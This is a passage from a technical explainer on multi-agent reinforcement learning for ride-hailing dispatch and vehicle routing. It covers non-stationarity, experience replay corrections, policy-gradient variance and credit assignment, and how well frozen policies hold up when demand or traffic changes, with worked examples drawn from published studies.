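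A longer memory doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each driver instead calculates how often the others have gone to A over all past days, then picks the zone that would pay better if each of them independently kept going to A at that rate. The rate settles at about 77%, where the two zones appear to pay equally well. But because the drivers share the same history, they all make the same choice each day, with all ten going to A on about 77% of days and to B on the rest. Someone who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that learning had converged. The drivers earn about 53 a day, whereas they would earn about 77 if each independently had a 77% chance of going to A.

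*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms by how they handle other agents that change. The simplest ones ignore the change, and slightly better ones forget old data. More elaborate ones prepare for particular kinds of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about what the opponent believes. The drivers who average over their whole history ignore the change, and those who look only at yesterday forget everything older. Reasoning one step further wouldn't help either if all ten did it, because drivers who expect everyone else in B would all choose A.

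Slower adjustment does help, even when drivers have the same information and are just as selfish. If each driver who would gain by switching has only a 10% chance of doing so, usually one or two move at a time. Eventually there are seven drivers in A and three in B, and they stay there because nobody gains by moving.

In some games, players keep changing their strategies even when they take turns learning. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, her opponent learns to play scissors, then she learns to play rock, and so on. The best replies keep cycling because no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium.

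### Old experience goes stale

Deep Q-learning has a further difficulty because it reuses old data. The program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and it trains on random batches of these records. This technique, called experience replay, gets more use out of the data and keeps the neural network from fitting only its latest experience, but it relies on old records still describing the world accurately.

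Suppose half of a driver's records come from a period when the other driver went to cell 1 20% of the time, and the other half are recent, from a period when the other driver went there 90% of the time. Averaged over all the records, going to cell 1 seems to be worth 15.38 yuan, which is more than staying. But under the other driver's current policy, going is worth only 13.84 yuan, which makes it no better than staying.

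Foerster and colleagues tested two corrections. The first multiplies each record's influence on training by an importance weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi^{-i}_{\text{now}}(a^{-i}|s)}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{then}}(a^{-i}|s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the other agents would take the recorded actions today, and the denominator is the probability that they would take them at the time of recording. In the old half of the driver's memory, a record in which the other driver stayed home gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and one in which she went gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The weighted average of the old records is then 0.8 × 0.125 × 17.8 + 0.2 × 4.5 × 13.4 = 13.84 yuan, which is the correct current value.

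In larger groups, the weights become very large or very small because the ratios of all the other agents are multiplied together. If nine other drivers each raise their probability of going from 50% to 90%, a record in which all nine went gets a weight of about 198, and one in which all nine stayed gets about one two-millionth. A few records then dominate training. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2 and scaled them down according to the number of agents. This makes training steadier, but the weights no longer exactly correct the average. The method also needs the other agents' action probabilities, which a company has for its own simulated fleet but not for a rival's.

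The second correction keeps old records at full weight but labels each with the stage of training it came from. An agent's action values would be stationary if its inputs included the other agents' policies, but those policies are neural networks with far too many parameters to feed in. Foerster and colleagues noticed that the agent only has to distinguish the policies that occur in its memory, which form a single sequence over the course of training. Two numbers, which they call a fingerprint, were enough to mark a place in that sequence: the count of training rounds so far and the current rate of random exploration. The network can then learn that going to cell 1 was worth more in round 200 than in round 2,000.

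They tested both corrections in the video game StarCraft, in battles of three soldiers against three and five against five. A separate learning agent controlled each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in program controlled the other. All the learning agents shared one reward.

Plain replay beat training without replay in every setting, even with stale records. Without replay, the agents overfitted to their latest behaviour once random exploration became rare. When the network's input covered only the current moment, importance weights improved slightly on plain replay and fingerprints improved on it greatly. With a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier in the battle, the gains were smaller, and neither correction helped in the three-soldier battles. Foerster and colleagues found that a recurrent network could partly infer a record's age by itself, since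 a record in which teammates move at random is probably from early in training.

A fingerprint shows which stage of training the data on other agents' behaviour came from, so the policy can still learn from old data. It covers only agents in the same training run, so it does not prepare the policy for a competitor who starts learning after deployment.

Outside games, Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, tested the effect of adding one more learner. They trained a program at one router in a simulated computer network to choose where to send data requests, then trained the same program again while a neighbouring router was also learning. Its reward was lower and fluctuated more in the second run. Non-stationarity doesn't explain the whole drop, because the neighbour already used the best route in the first run but was trying out worse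 ones in the second. Replay reduced the fluctuation but also kept rewards from improving during training, as expected when the stored records are outdated. With four routers and a single stream of requests, a simple rule that always uses the route with the shortest delay delivered 10–36% more data than the learning routers.

### Ten learning cars on two routes

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) studies the question on a deliberately small road network. Each of 22 drivers makes one trip a day and chooses between two routes that cross. Route 0 is shorter, but its cars have to give way to those on route 1. The best outcome is for everyone to take route 0, because then nobody has to wait at the crossing. The average trip then takes 53.1 seconds, compared with 65.9 in the worse arrangement.

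At first all the drivers are simulated humans, who adjust their choices from day to day until traffic settles. Some then switch to automated vehicles that learn their routes by reinforcement learning, with shorter travel time as the reward. When only one vehicle was learning, it found the best route with every algorithm Psarou and colleagues tried. When ten were learning at once, only those trained with IPPO or MAPPO did so within 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of commuting. Some of the other algorithms failed even with four vehicles learning.

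*Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best outcome for the system in this network is also the best for each driver. The ten cars still miss it, so selfishness does not explain these failures. In the two-zone example, by contrast, drivers lose 8 at equilibrium because their interests conflict with the group's.

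An invented version with two cars shows how this can happen. If both cars take route 0, each needs 50 seconds. A car on route 1 always needs 60 seconds, but it makes a car on route 0 wait, so that car needs 90.

If a lone learner's neighbour always takes route 0, the learner finds that route 0 takes 50 seconds and route 1 takes 60, so it chooses route 0 too. Two learners that both begin by choosing at random get different data. Route 0 takes an average of 70 seconds and route 1 takes 60, so each learns to prefer route 1. Once both are there, a car that tries route 0 needs 90 seconds, so neither goes back. In this equilibrium, each car spends 10 seconds a day more than it would if both took route 0. For route 0 to become attractive to one car again, the other would have to choose it more than 75% of the time while still finding it slower.

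The ten cars probably failed in this way with some algorithms and kept oscillating with others. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper on the same network, suggests that the rewards mattered at least as much as the algorithm. With purely selfish rewards, the vehicles' trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds across three methods. When the reward also counted the delay each vehicle caused to other learning vehicles, trips fell to 57 or 58 seconds, and the human drivers' trips became shorter too. The three methods tested with selfish rewards included MAPPO, which had reached the best outcome in the earlier paper, so its success there did not carry over to every set-up.

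In the main tests, the human drivers kept their settled habits while the vehicles learned. Real drivers would respond to the new traffic, and each driver who adapted would change the conditions for everyone else. Psarou and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which the humans adapted. They point out that there is no accurate model of human route choice, so training in simulation cannot fully prepare vehicles for these reactions, while training on real streets would expose a city to years of trial and error.

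The latest version of the study also varies departure times, so the same choices no longer produce the same traffic every day. Psarou reports that the vehicles then missed the best outcome even after extensive training. In a model of the street network of Ingolstadt, Germany, they did not converge after many simulated days, and travel times kept varying. The random departures add noise to each vehicle's training signal, so these two results combine the effects of simultaneous learning and noise.

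Centralization helped only in some cases, and it would require the operator to collect travellers' destinations. Of the seven algorithms that Psarou lists, four share information among the vehicles during training. With ten learners, MAPPO was the only one of those four to reach the best outcome. IPPO, which shares no information, also reached it.

### When independent learning works

In independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), each agent adjusts its own policy directly, with a built-in limit that discourages large changes in any one update. MAPPO adds a critic that sees information from all the agents during training. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (de Witt et al., 2020) reports that IPPO matched or beat leading methods with shared training on many of that benchmark's battles, and suggests that IPPO copes well with some forms of non-stationarity.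 In traffic-signal control, independent learners also outperformed two coordinated methods on the RESCO benchmark's street networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt.

Two features of IPPO may explain why it copes with the difficulties described so far. It changes its policy in small steps, which keeps the other agents' environments from shifting quickly, much as when drivers switch zones with a 10% chance. It also trains on fresh experience and then discards it, so it doesn't build up a large store of stale records. In Psarou and colleagues' tests with ten vehicles, the two successful algorithms both work this way, while the five that failed normally rely on replay. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the tests covered so few algorithms and MAPPO had a weaker result in the follow-up.

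Small steps also matter in the theory. Games that have a potential, as congestion games do, are called potential games. Let $\theta^i$ be the adjustable numbers that define agent $i$'s policy, and let $\Phi$ be the potential. Since $\Phi$ changes by exactly the mover's gain,

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}V^i(\theta)=\nabla_{\theta^i}\Phi(\theta)\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

The symbol $\nabla_{\theta^i}$ is the direction in which a small change to agent $i$'s policy raises the quantity fastest. If all agents take a small step that improves their own values, together they move uphill on $\Phi$, as a single learner improving a single objective would. For small enough steps the potential keeps rising, so the agents cannot circle. In 2021, Leonardos and colleagues proved that independent learning of this kind converges to an approximate equilibrium in Markov potential games, which extend the idea to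 games with changing states.

The ten drivers who follow yesterday's earnings are playing a potential game, but they still oscillate because they switch zones with certainty, which overshoots the maximum of the potential function every time. If they instead shifted their probabilities a little each day, all ten would first drift towards going to A about 77% of the time. Small differences between them would then grow until seven drivers nearly always went to A and three nearly always went to B.

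The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but not a good one. In the invented two-car game, for example, which is also a potential game, small steps from random behaviour lead both cars to route 1. The theorem's conditions can also fail in a realistic market. Rosenthal's proof requires that the payoff from a resource depend only on how many players choose it, but the delay on route 0 also depends on the traffic on route 1 and on who arrives first. In dispatch, current choices determine where the cars will be an hour later, so even if the drivers' choices form a potential game at each moment, the game over the whole day may not be one. Price competition between platforms can also fall outside the class of potential games.

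Wen, Zhao and Jaillet's repositioning experiment shows that learning can be useful without a guarantee. Their vehicles beat a simple rule, though that is a much easier standard than the best possible outcome.

How success is measured also explains part of the difference between the discouraging Ingolstadt result and a newer one from the same research group. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,035 drivers in Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. After 300 days, about 414 of them switched to vehicles that learned independently for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, a simple method that improves the policy directly from fresh experience, as IPPO does. The researchers then froze the learned policies and measured travel times over 100 more days.

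The learning vehicles' trips were 3.7% shorter than those of the human drivers they had replaced. Everyone else's trips became 1.7% longer, and the average over all drivers became 0.5% shorter. With a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across three repetitions, the overall improvement is uncertain, but the gain for the learners and the loss for the others are clear.

Hundreds of simultaneous learners therefore reached policies that served them better than the human drivers' habits had. The earlier experiments used a harder standard, the best possible outcome. Learning was also easier here because departure times stayed the same every day and about 60% of the traffic was human drivers, whose habits were fixed before the vehicles began learning.

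## Noise in training and its growth with the number of agents

Learning agents also have to cope with noise, which is random variation in the training data. Unlike non-stationarity, noise remains even if nobody else is learning. In the two-driver example, suppose the other driver goes to cell 1 with a fixed probability of 50%. Going is then worth 15.6 yuan on average to the first driver, but each attempt brings her 20 yuan if she finds a passenger and 9 if she doesn't, a standard deviation of about 5.4 yuan. She would need roughly 45 attempts to tell reliably from her average that going beats the 14 yuan from staying.

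More data reduces noise but doesn't remove non-stationarity, and each problem makes the other worse. Collecting 45 attempts takes time, and a driver who is still learning may have changed her policy long before the last one.

Some noise comes from random demand, which a lone driver faces too. Other agents add more when they explore, trying random actions to learn. If all agents share one reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. The critic, which estimates value and guides changes to the policy, also makes errors.

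### A booking that needs every car

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, by Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), contains a much-cited proposition about how quickly noise can overwhelm learning. In a dispatch version, a group booking needs $N$ cars and yields a reward of 1 only if all $N$ drivers accept. Driver $i$ accepts with probability $\theta_i$, which starts at 0.5 for every driver.

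Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and IPPO, estimate from experience how to change these probabilities. The simplest estimate from one sample is

$$\hat g_i=R\;\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log P(a_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $P(a_i)$ is the probability of the action that driver $i$ took. At 50%, the second factor is +2 if she accepted and −2 if she declined, so a rewarded action becomes more likely.

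The expected reward is $\theta_1\theta_2\cdots\theta_N$. Its true gradient is $0.5^{N-1}$ for every driver, so every driver should accept more often. A sampled gradient points in this direction only if all $N$ drivers accept, which has probability $0.5^N$. Every other sample has a reward of zero and leaves the policies unchanged.

| Drivers | Chance of a useful sample | Average samples per useful one | Signal-to-noise ratio |
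|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 1,024 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.000095% | 1,048,576 | 0.00098 |

The last column shows the average of the gradient estimate divided by its standard deviation. The variance falls as $N$ grows, because nearly all samples are zero, but the average falls faster than the standard deviation. Lowe and colleagues point this out, although they introduce the example as a case of growing variance.

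The proposition as printed is slightly wrong because it gives the reward whether all agents accept or all decline. At 50%, the contributions of these two outcomes to the gradient cancel, so the true gradient is zero and no sample can point in its direction. Partway through, the proof switches to a reward for action 1 only, and the result holds for that reward. The proof also omits the factor of 2 in the estimate, which doesn't affect the probability.

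The example is a worst case, because most trips in dispatch need only one car. It is difficult mainly because success is rare, and measuring each driver's contribution better would help only a little. Even if every driver knew exactly what her own choice had changed, a sample would be useful only when at most one driver declined, which happens about once in 50,000 samples with 20 drivers.

### One driver's share of a fleet's total

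Noise grows much more slowly when each driver contributes separately to the total. Suppose each of $N$ drivers is offered her own trip worth 1 and accepts it with probability 50%, and the platform rewards every driver with the fleet's total. Accepting always adds 1 to that total, but with 1,000 drivers, the choices of the other 999 give it a standard deviation of about 16. A driver who compares her average reward when she accepts with her average when she declines needs about 4,000 samples before the difference clearly stands out. With 20 drivers, she needs only 76.

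The number of samples here grows in proportion to the number of drivers instead of doubling with each one. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general limit of this kind. They compared two gradient estimates for the same agent. One uses a critic that sees all agents' actions, and the other uses a critic that sees only the agent's own action and averages over everyone else's. If both critics are exact, the variances differ by at most

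$$\text{Var}(\hat g_i^{\,\text{joint}})-\text{Var}(\hat g_i^{\,\text{own}})\;\le\;(N-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that one agent's action can raise or lower the value compared with that agent's average action, and $B$ is the largest size of the factor that multiplies the reward. In the separate-trips example, $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $B$ is 2 and nothing happens later, so the limit is $N-1$, which equals the actual difference.

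*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, once the critics are accurate, a critic with access to every agent's actions gives the same gradient on average as a critic without that access, with at least as much variance. This contradicts a common intuition, which Lowe and colleagues suggest at the end of their proof, that such a critic reduces the variance by removing uncertainty about the other agents. In the paper's example, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka 1, and any other combination nothing.

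If the second agent picks milk half the time and vodka the other half, a critic given only the first agent's choice assigns a value of 1.5 to cereal and 0.5 to pickles. Every update then favours cereal. A critic given both choices assigns cereal a value of 3 when the second agent picks milk and 0 when it picks vodka. The updates still favour cereal on average, but they vary more.

The accuracy assumption matters because the critic that sees both choices only has to learn four fixed numbers, whereas the other has to average over a partner whose behavior may be changing. Seeing everyone's actions can therefore reduce errors in the critic while adding noise to the policy updates. In practice, the reduction in error has often seemed worth the added noise. MADDPG, the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues built around such a critic, is no longer widely used, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training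 for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that many later methods adopted the critic.

### Rewarding each agent for what it changed

The usual answer to a shared reward is to estimate each agent's contribution, a problem known as credit assignment. A difference reward does this by comparing the actual total with what the total would have been if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$:

$$D_i=R(a^i,a^{-i})-R(c_i,a^{-i})$$

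Suppose each driver's default action is to stay off the road. In the earlier example with ten drivers and two zones, selfish drivers settled with seven in A, one more than the best split. Any six of them could serve all of A's requests, so each driver in A has a difference reward of 0 but would have 8 in B. Difference rewards therefore lead one more driver to move to B, which raises the total to its maximum of 92. They also correct the outcome in Lin and colleagues' example of orders worth 10 and 100, where averaging the reward sent both drivers to the larger order. The second driver adds nothing by going there and would add 10 by staying to serve the smaller order.

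Difference rewards therefore remove both noise and the incentive to crowd. But computing them requires knowing what would have happened had the agent not taken its action. This is easy in a small example but hard in a city, where reassigning one car can change many later trips.

COMA, an algorithm from 2018, has a critic estimate the comparison instead. It subtracts a counterfactual baseline, which is the average value of all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by their probabilities, while everyone else's actions stay as they were:

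$$A_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'^i}\pi^i(a'^i|s)\,Q(s,a'^i,a^{-i})$$

In the separate-trips example, a driver's baseline is the other drivers' total plus 0.5. Subtracting it from the total reward leaves +0.5 if she accepts her trip and −0.5 if she declines, however many drivers there are, so all the noise disappears. Kuba and colleagues proved that with this baseline, the upper bound on the extra variance no longer contains the number of agents.

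No baseline can remove everything, as their breakdown of the variance shows:

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_i)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g_i|s]\big)}_{\text{state}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}_{a^{-i}}(\mathbb{E}[\hat g_i|s,a^{-i}])\big]}_{\text{other agents' actions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a^{-i}}\big[\text{Var}_{a^i}(\hat g_i)\big]}_{\text{own action}}$$

A baseline changes only the last term. The middle term is zero when the trips are separate, because the other drivers never affect whether accepting is a good idea. In the two-driver example they do, since going to cell 1 raises the pair's total by 3.8 yuan if the other driver stays and lowers it by 5 yuan if she goes too. This difference comes from crowding itself, and no baseline removes it from the gradient.

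COMA's baseline isn't the best one for the last term either. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest variance, which gives more weight to rarely chosen actions. In their example, an agent chooses among actions worth 2, 1 and 100 with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and leaves a variance of 1,015, while the improved baseline is about 43.7 and leaves a variance of 673. They added the improved baseline to a multi-agent form of PPO and tested it on StarCraft battles and simulated robots. Gradients were steadier in all eight tasks, but the effect ranged from a reduction of two-thirds in one StarCraft battle to about 3% for a hopping robot, which is within the margin of error.

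*Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppe, Enders and colleagues, 2023) applies counterfactual baselines to robotaxi dispatch in Manhattan. The method treats every possible pairing of a vehicle and a request as an agent that accepts or rejects the request, and a matching step then makes the final assignment. Earlier training rewarded each agent only for the profit from its own trip, which can conflict with the fleet's profit, so the new method rewards the fleet's profit instead.

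COMA's baseline did not work unchanged because the underlying algorithm averages over all of an agent's possible actions. The average of $A_i$ over those actions is always zero, so the reward dropped out of training. Hoppe and colleagues therefore weighted all actions equally in the baseline early in training, and later weighted them by probabilities from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

With credit assignment, this version of the shared reward beat individual rewards, but it failed to converge beyond medium-sized problems. The researchers attribute the failure partly to each agent having less influence on the fleet's profit as the fleet grows. They solved this by starting with individual rewards and gradually shifting to the shared one. In tests with 6 to 100 vehicles, the gain over individual rewards was up to 2% on average and up to 6% on single dates.

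### Paying for exploration on a live platform

A learner's own exploration also adds noise, and on a real platform the bad decisions it causes cost money. *A Policy-Improved Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Framework* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures this cost in a simulator based on data from Beijing. The learner is one of five companies that offer rides through the same app, where passengers can request a cheaper service called Discount Express. Every 15 minutes, it decides what share of its drivers in each of 37 areas should accept discount orders, which pay 30% less than ordinary ones.

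At each rival, a fixed 30% of drivers accept discount orders. Since the rivals never learn, the experiment largely separates noise from non-stationarity.

The learner uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one neural network outputs the shares and another, the critic, estimates their value. To explore, it adds a random number to each share, with a standard deviation that shrinks to zero during training. Dai and colleagues tried starting standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with 20 runs of 100 simulated days each. At 0.5, the random number is initially more than 50 percentage points above or below zero about a third of the time.

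With a noise level of 0.1, daily revenue rose quickly within the first 20 days. Revenue was poor early on at the two higher levels, but all three levels ended with similar revenue, partly because the added noise had faded by then and the platform was following its learned policy almost exactly. Still, the noisy early data did not make the policy permanently worse.

To improve the early days, Dai and colleagues added a component called a refiner, and named the result pi-DDPG. Before the platform acts, the refiner adjusts each proposed share $a_i$ to

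$$a_i'=\text{clip}(w_i a_i+b_i,\;0,\;1)$$

where the clip keeps the share between 0 and 1. It starts with $w_i=1$ and $b_i=0$, which leaves the proposal unchanged, and then changes both numbers in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the proposed share is 0.6 and the critic's estimate rises by 0.2 per unit of share, one step of size 0.1 gives $w_i=1.012$ and $b_i=0.02$, so the share becomes about 0.627. The refiner takes one such step on the first day and one more each day up to ten, because the critic is unreliable at first.

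Over the first 100 days, the refiner raised revenue by 5–15% for one platform and often by more than 10% for another. The largest gains, up to 100% in some episodes, went to the platform with the fewest drivers. Many of its areas had a single driver, so any share between 0 and 1 had to become either 0 or 1. Final performance was about the same with or without the refiner.

These results don't show whether the refiner protects against heavy exploration noise, because Dai and colleagues ran the noise comparison on plain DDPG. The critic's estimate also rose after refinement, typically by up to 2%, but that is weak evidence because the refiner works by raising that estimate and will move towards a bad action if the critic overvalues it.

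Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they studied only one learning platform, and that rivals may adopt reinforcement learning too. The companies' policies would then change in response to one another, which the fixed 30% rules out. They also leave fairness between drivers with different settings to future work. Their simulation assumes that drivers always follow the platform's instructions, so it leaves out the noise that drivers would add by ignoring them.

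### Learning without a critic

Another way to avoid the critic's errors is to train without a critic. Zhao and Li (2025) propose this in *One Step is Enough* for ride-sharing fleets in which several passengers can share a car. Their method, One-Step Policy Optimization (OSPO), assumes that all vehicles are identical and follow the same policy. It also assumes that trips soon scatter the vehicles across the city, so a vehicle's current location has little effect on its later earnings.

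The advantage of an action is its immediate reward, plus the value of the vehicle's next state, minus the value of its current state. If every vehicle has nearly the same value at any given time, the future terms are the same for all of them and cancel when the method compares each vehicle with the fleet's average. What remains is

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of the fleet's rewards at that step. If three vehicles earn 12, 8 and 4 yuan, the policy makes the first assignment more likely, the third less likely, and leaves the second alone. Zhao and Li also add a penalty when the gap between vehicles' total rewards widens.

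The method was trained on half an hour of Manhattan demand, with 1,000 vehicles and 3,726 orders. In tests with 2,850, 3,114 and 3,577 orders, it earned more than every established method in the comparison. With 3,910 orders, more than in training, it earned 1.3% less than the best of them. The two strongest methods in that test both used information about neighbouring vehicles, and such information may matter more when the fleet is busy.

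In Queens, which is larger and has fewer orders per unit of area, OSPO earned 3% more than the best established method and served 67% of requests instead of 66%. Its passengers had the shortest waits for pickup but the longest detours. Hoppe and colleagues' method with a fleet-wide reward earned 4% more there than the older version with individual rewards, but less than two methods that use independent learning.

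The comparison also supports the concern about critics in large fleets. MAPPO, whose critic uses information from all the agents, found the best routes for ten cars in one of Psarou and colleagues' experiments. But with this fleet it failed to converge, which Zhao and Li attribute to the size of the critic's input. IPPO, which gives each agent a critic based on local information, did relatively well. A basic policy gradient method, which has no critic and nothing in its place, varied widely and learned slowly.

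The argument that one step is enough has a gap, however. Zhao and Li prove that the relative difference between vehicles' values can be made small when the discount factor is close to 1. But the policy compares rewards from single trips, so what matters is the difference in yuan. In their test, future rewards varied by 13.45% with a vehicle's starting location. If a vehicle can expect another 100 yuan, that is about 13 yuan, more than the 12-yuan trip in the first example. To keep the difference in yuan small, Zhao and Li assume that values have an upper limit, which is true over a fixed period. But their proof about relative differences relies on values growing without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

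Zhao and Li reject the objection that OSPO is short-sighted, partly because performance dropped when they removed the comparison with the fleet's average. But that average is mainly a baseline. Subtracting it reduces noise and hardly changes which actions the policy favours on average, so the drop in performance doesn't show that OSPO accounts for long-term effects.

Whether OSPO needs to look ahead depends on the city. Suppose one trip pays 12 yuan and ends in a quiet suburb where the vehicle can expect to earn another 5, while a second pays 9 and ends downtown, where it can expect another 13. OSPO favours the first trip, although it is worth 17 yuan in total and the second is worth 22. Such choices could be common in a morning rush when most passengers travel the same way, or in an outlying district with few return trips. Mixed fleets also break the assumption, and Zhao and Li add that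 the method does not suit tasks in which some agents must give up their own reward for the group. Half-hour training periods are also short, given that the effect of a badly placed car may appear only later in the day.

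## Demand, traffic and rivals that differ from training

More training data averages out noise, but only if it comes from the conditions in which the policy will operate. Most dispatch policies do not change after training ends. They still react to the cars and requests they observe, but with rules that suited the training conditions. If demand shifts, traffic slows or a rival cuts its prices, those rules may lead to poor choices.

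However, a frozen policy can still be right after conditions change. In the one-driver example, the driver would do better by staying where she was only if the chance of a match in cell 1 fell from 80% to below about 45%. Above that level, retraining wouldn't change the policy's choice, so it would recover none of the lost income.

### How much a wrong model can cost

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value can change when the real world differs from the model. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an early version, and the constants below are those in Nan Jiang's lecture notes on tabular reinforcement learning. Let $P$ and $R$ be the transition rule and rewards in training, and $P'$ and $R'$ those in deployment. The transition error is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, in the state and action where it is largest:

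$$\varepsilon_P=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|P(s'|s,a)-P'(s'|s,a)\right|$$

This way of adding up differences is called the L1 norm. The reward error $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference between $R$ and $R'$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no policy can be worth more than $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and for every policy and starting state

$$\left|V_\pi(s)-V'_\pi(s)\right|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

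Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the maximum reward is 1, the rewards are correct and the transition error is 0.1. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An error of 0.1 means 5% of the probability has moved from some next states to others, since the sum counts each shift twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. At worst, that 5% moves from a state with value 10 to a state with value 0, which lowers the expected value by 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting. The same can happen at every later step, so the bound is 0.45 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 out of a possible 10.

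This bounds the policy's drop from its training result. The frozen policy can fall short of the best policy for the new conditions by up to twice that bound, because the model's estimate of that policy's result may also have been 4.5 too low.

Actual losses are usually far smaller. Suppose a car earns 1 at every step in training, but in deployment it has a 5% chance per step of ending up in an area without requests. If it can never leave, its value drops from 10 to about 6.9, a loss of 3.1. If it drives back after one empty step, its value drops only to about 9.6, a loss of 0.4. The transition error is 0.1 in both cases.

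The bound is loose because it allows for the largest error at every step, and for errors that turn the best state into a worthless one. A badly placed taxi normally recovers after a trip or two. In the example with the car that drives back, the two places differ in value by only 1 instead of 10, and replacing $V_{\max}$ with that difference lowers the bound to 0.45, close to the actual loss.

The bound also grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. At 0.99, a common choice, the same transition error gives a bound of 495 when the highest possible value is only 100. The lemma then no longer excludes any possible loss, so the loss has to be measured in experiments.

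### A July policy in other months

Dai, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation*, tested a frozen policy on demand from other months. Their method, Atomic-PPO, controls 300 electric robotaxis in a simulated Manhattan divided into ten regions. Every five minutes it decides which cars take a passenger, move, charge or wait. Like Feng and colleagues' planner, it decides for one car at a time.

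The training demand came from New York trip records for July 2022. The researchers averaged the number of requests between each pair of regions in each hour across all Mondays to Thursdays, and the simulator generated random requests around those averages. They then compared the July policy with policies retrained for each month, using demand from June, August and September. They also calculated an upper limit on revenue by treating cars and requests as continuous flows.

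| Month | July policy, per day | Retrained policy, per day | July policy's share of the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $425,000 | $425,000 | 91% |
| August | $380,000 | $385,000 | 95% |
| September | $455,000 | $455,000 | 91% |

In July itself the policy earned $390,000, which was $10,000 more than in August. Retraining would have recovered only half of that difference. In September the policy earned more than it ever had in training. Its training result would therefore have been misleading in both months. The figures appear to be rounded to the nearest $5,000, so there could be a difference of about 1% in the rows that show none.

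This is good evidence that a dispatch policy doesn't need to be retrained every month, but the shift in conditions was mild. Judging by the upper limits, attainable revenue was about 7% lower in August than in July and 16% higher in September. Averaging over a month of working days also removes the effects of storms, concerts and holidays, and the test left out Fridays and weekends. Manhattan's commuting pattern was presumably much the same throughout.

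The fleet was also small for the demand. In July it served only 46% of requests in the evening rush and 58% in the morning. If some requests disappear, the cars can usually take others. Atomic-PPO is good at choosing among requests, and it still reached 89% of the upper limit in July when it couldn't send empty cars to other regions. A fleet with many idle cars would depend more on predicting where the next passengers will appear, so the same shift could reduce its performance more.

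Dai and colleagues also replaced the fixed trip times with times drawn at random from the records, and revenue stayed at $390,000. This result is weaker evidence about traffic shocks, because random delays to individual trips largely cancel out across 300 cars, whereas a snowstorm slows all of them at once. The researchers conclude that both training and operation tolerate the randomness, which suggests that the policy had already trained with random trip times before the test.

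### Slow roads in San Francisco

*RAST-MoE-RL* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests a matching policy under traffic shocks. In each zone of San Francisco, the policy can pair waiting passengers with drivers immediately or hold them a little longer in case a closer driver becomes free. Holding passengers delays their match but can shorten the time the car takes to reach them.

RAST-MoE is a neural network with 16 parts, called experts, of which it uses four for each decision. A small router chooses them according to the state of the whole city, which in principle lets one frozen policy behave differently at rush hour and at midnight. One expert is used mainly at the start of the evening peak, while a few others are used all day. Switching off either the most-used or the least-used experts made waits longer on test data, so even the rarely used ones were useful.

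The policy trained on ride-hailing trips from several separate periods of 2019 and was tested on periods it had not seen. Tang and colleagues then changed the travel times in two ways. For a citywide disturbance, they multiplied all of them by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. For local incidents, they chose stretches of 5 to 12 road segments and made every trip whose route crossed them take 1.5 to 3 times as long. Average waits for the car, in seconds, were:

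| Policy | Normal | Citywide disturbance | Local incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAST-MoE | 523 | 531 (+1.5%) | 566 (+8.2%) |
| Transformer, four times as large | 545 | 556 (+2.0%) | 626 (+14.9%) |
| Older learning method (ACER) | 596 | 638 (+7.0%) | 715 (+20.0%) |

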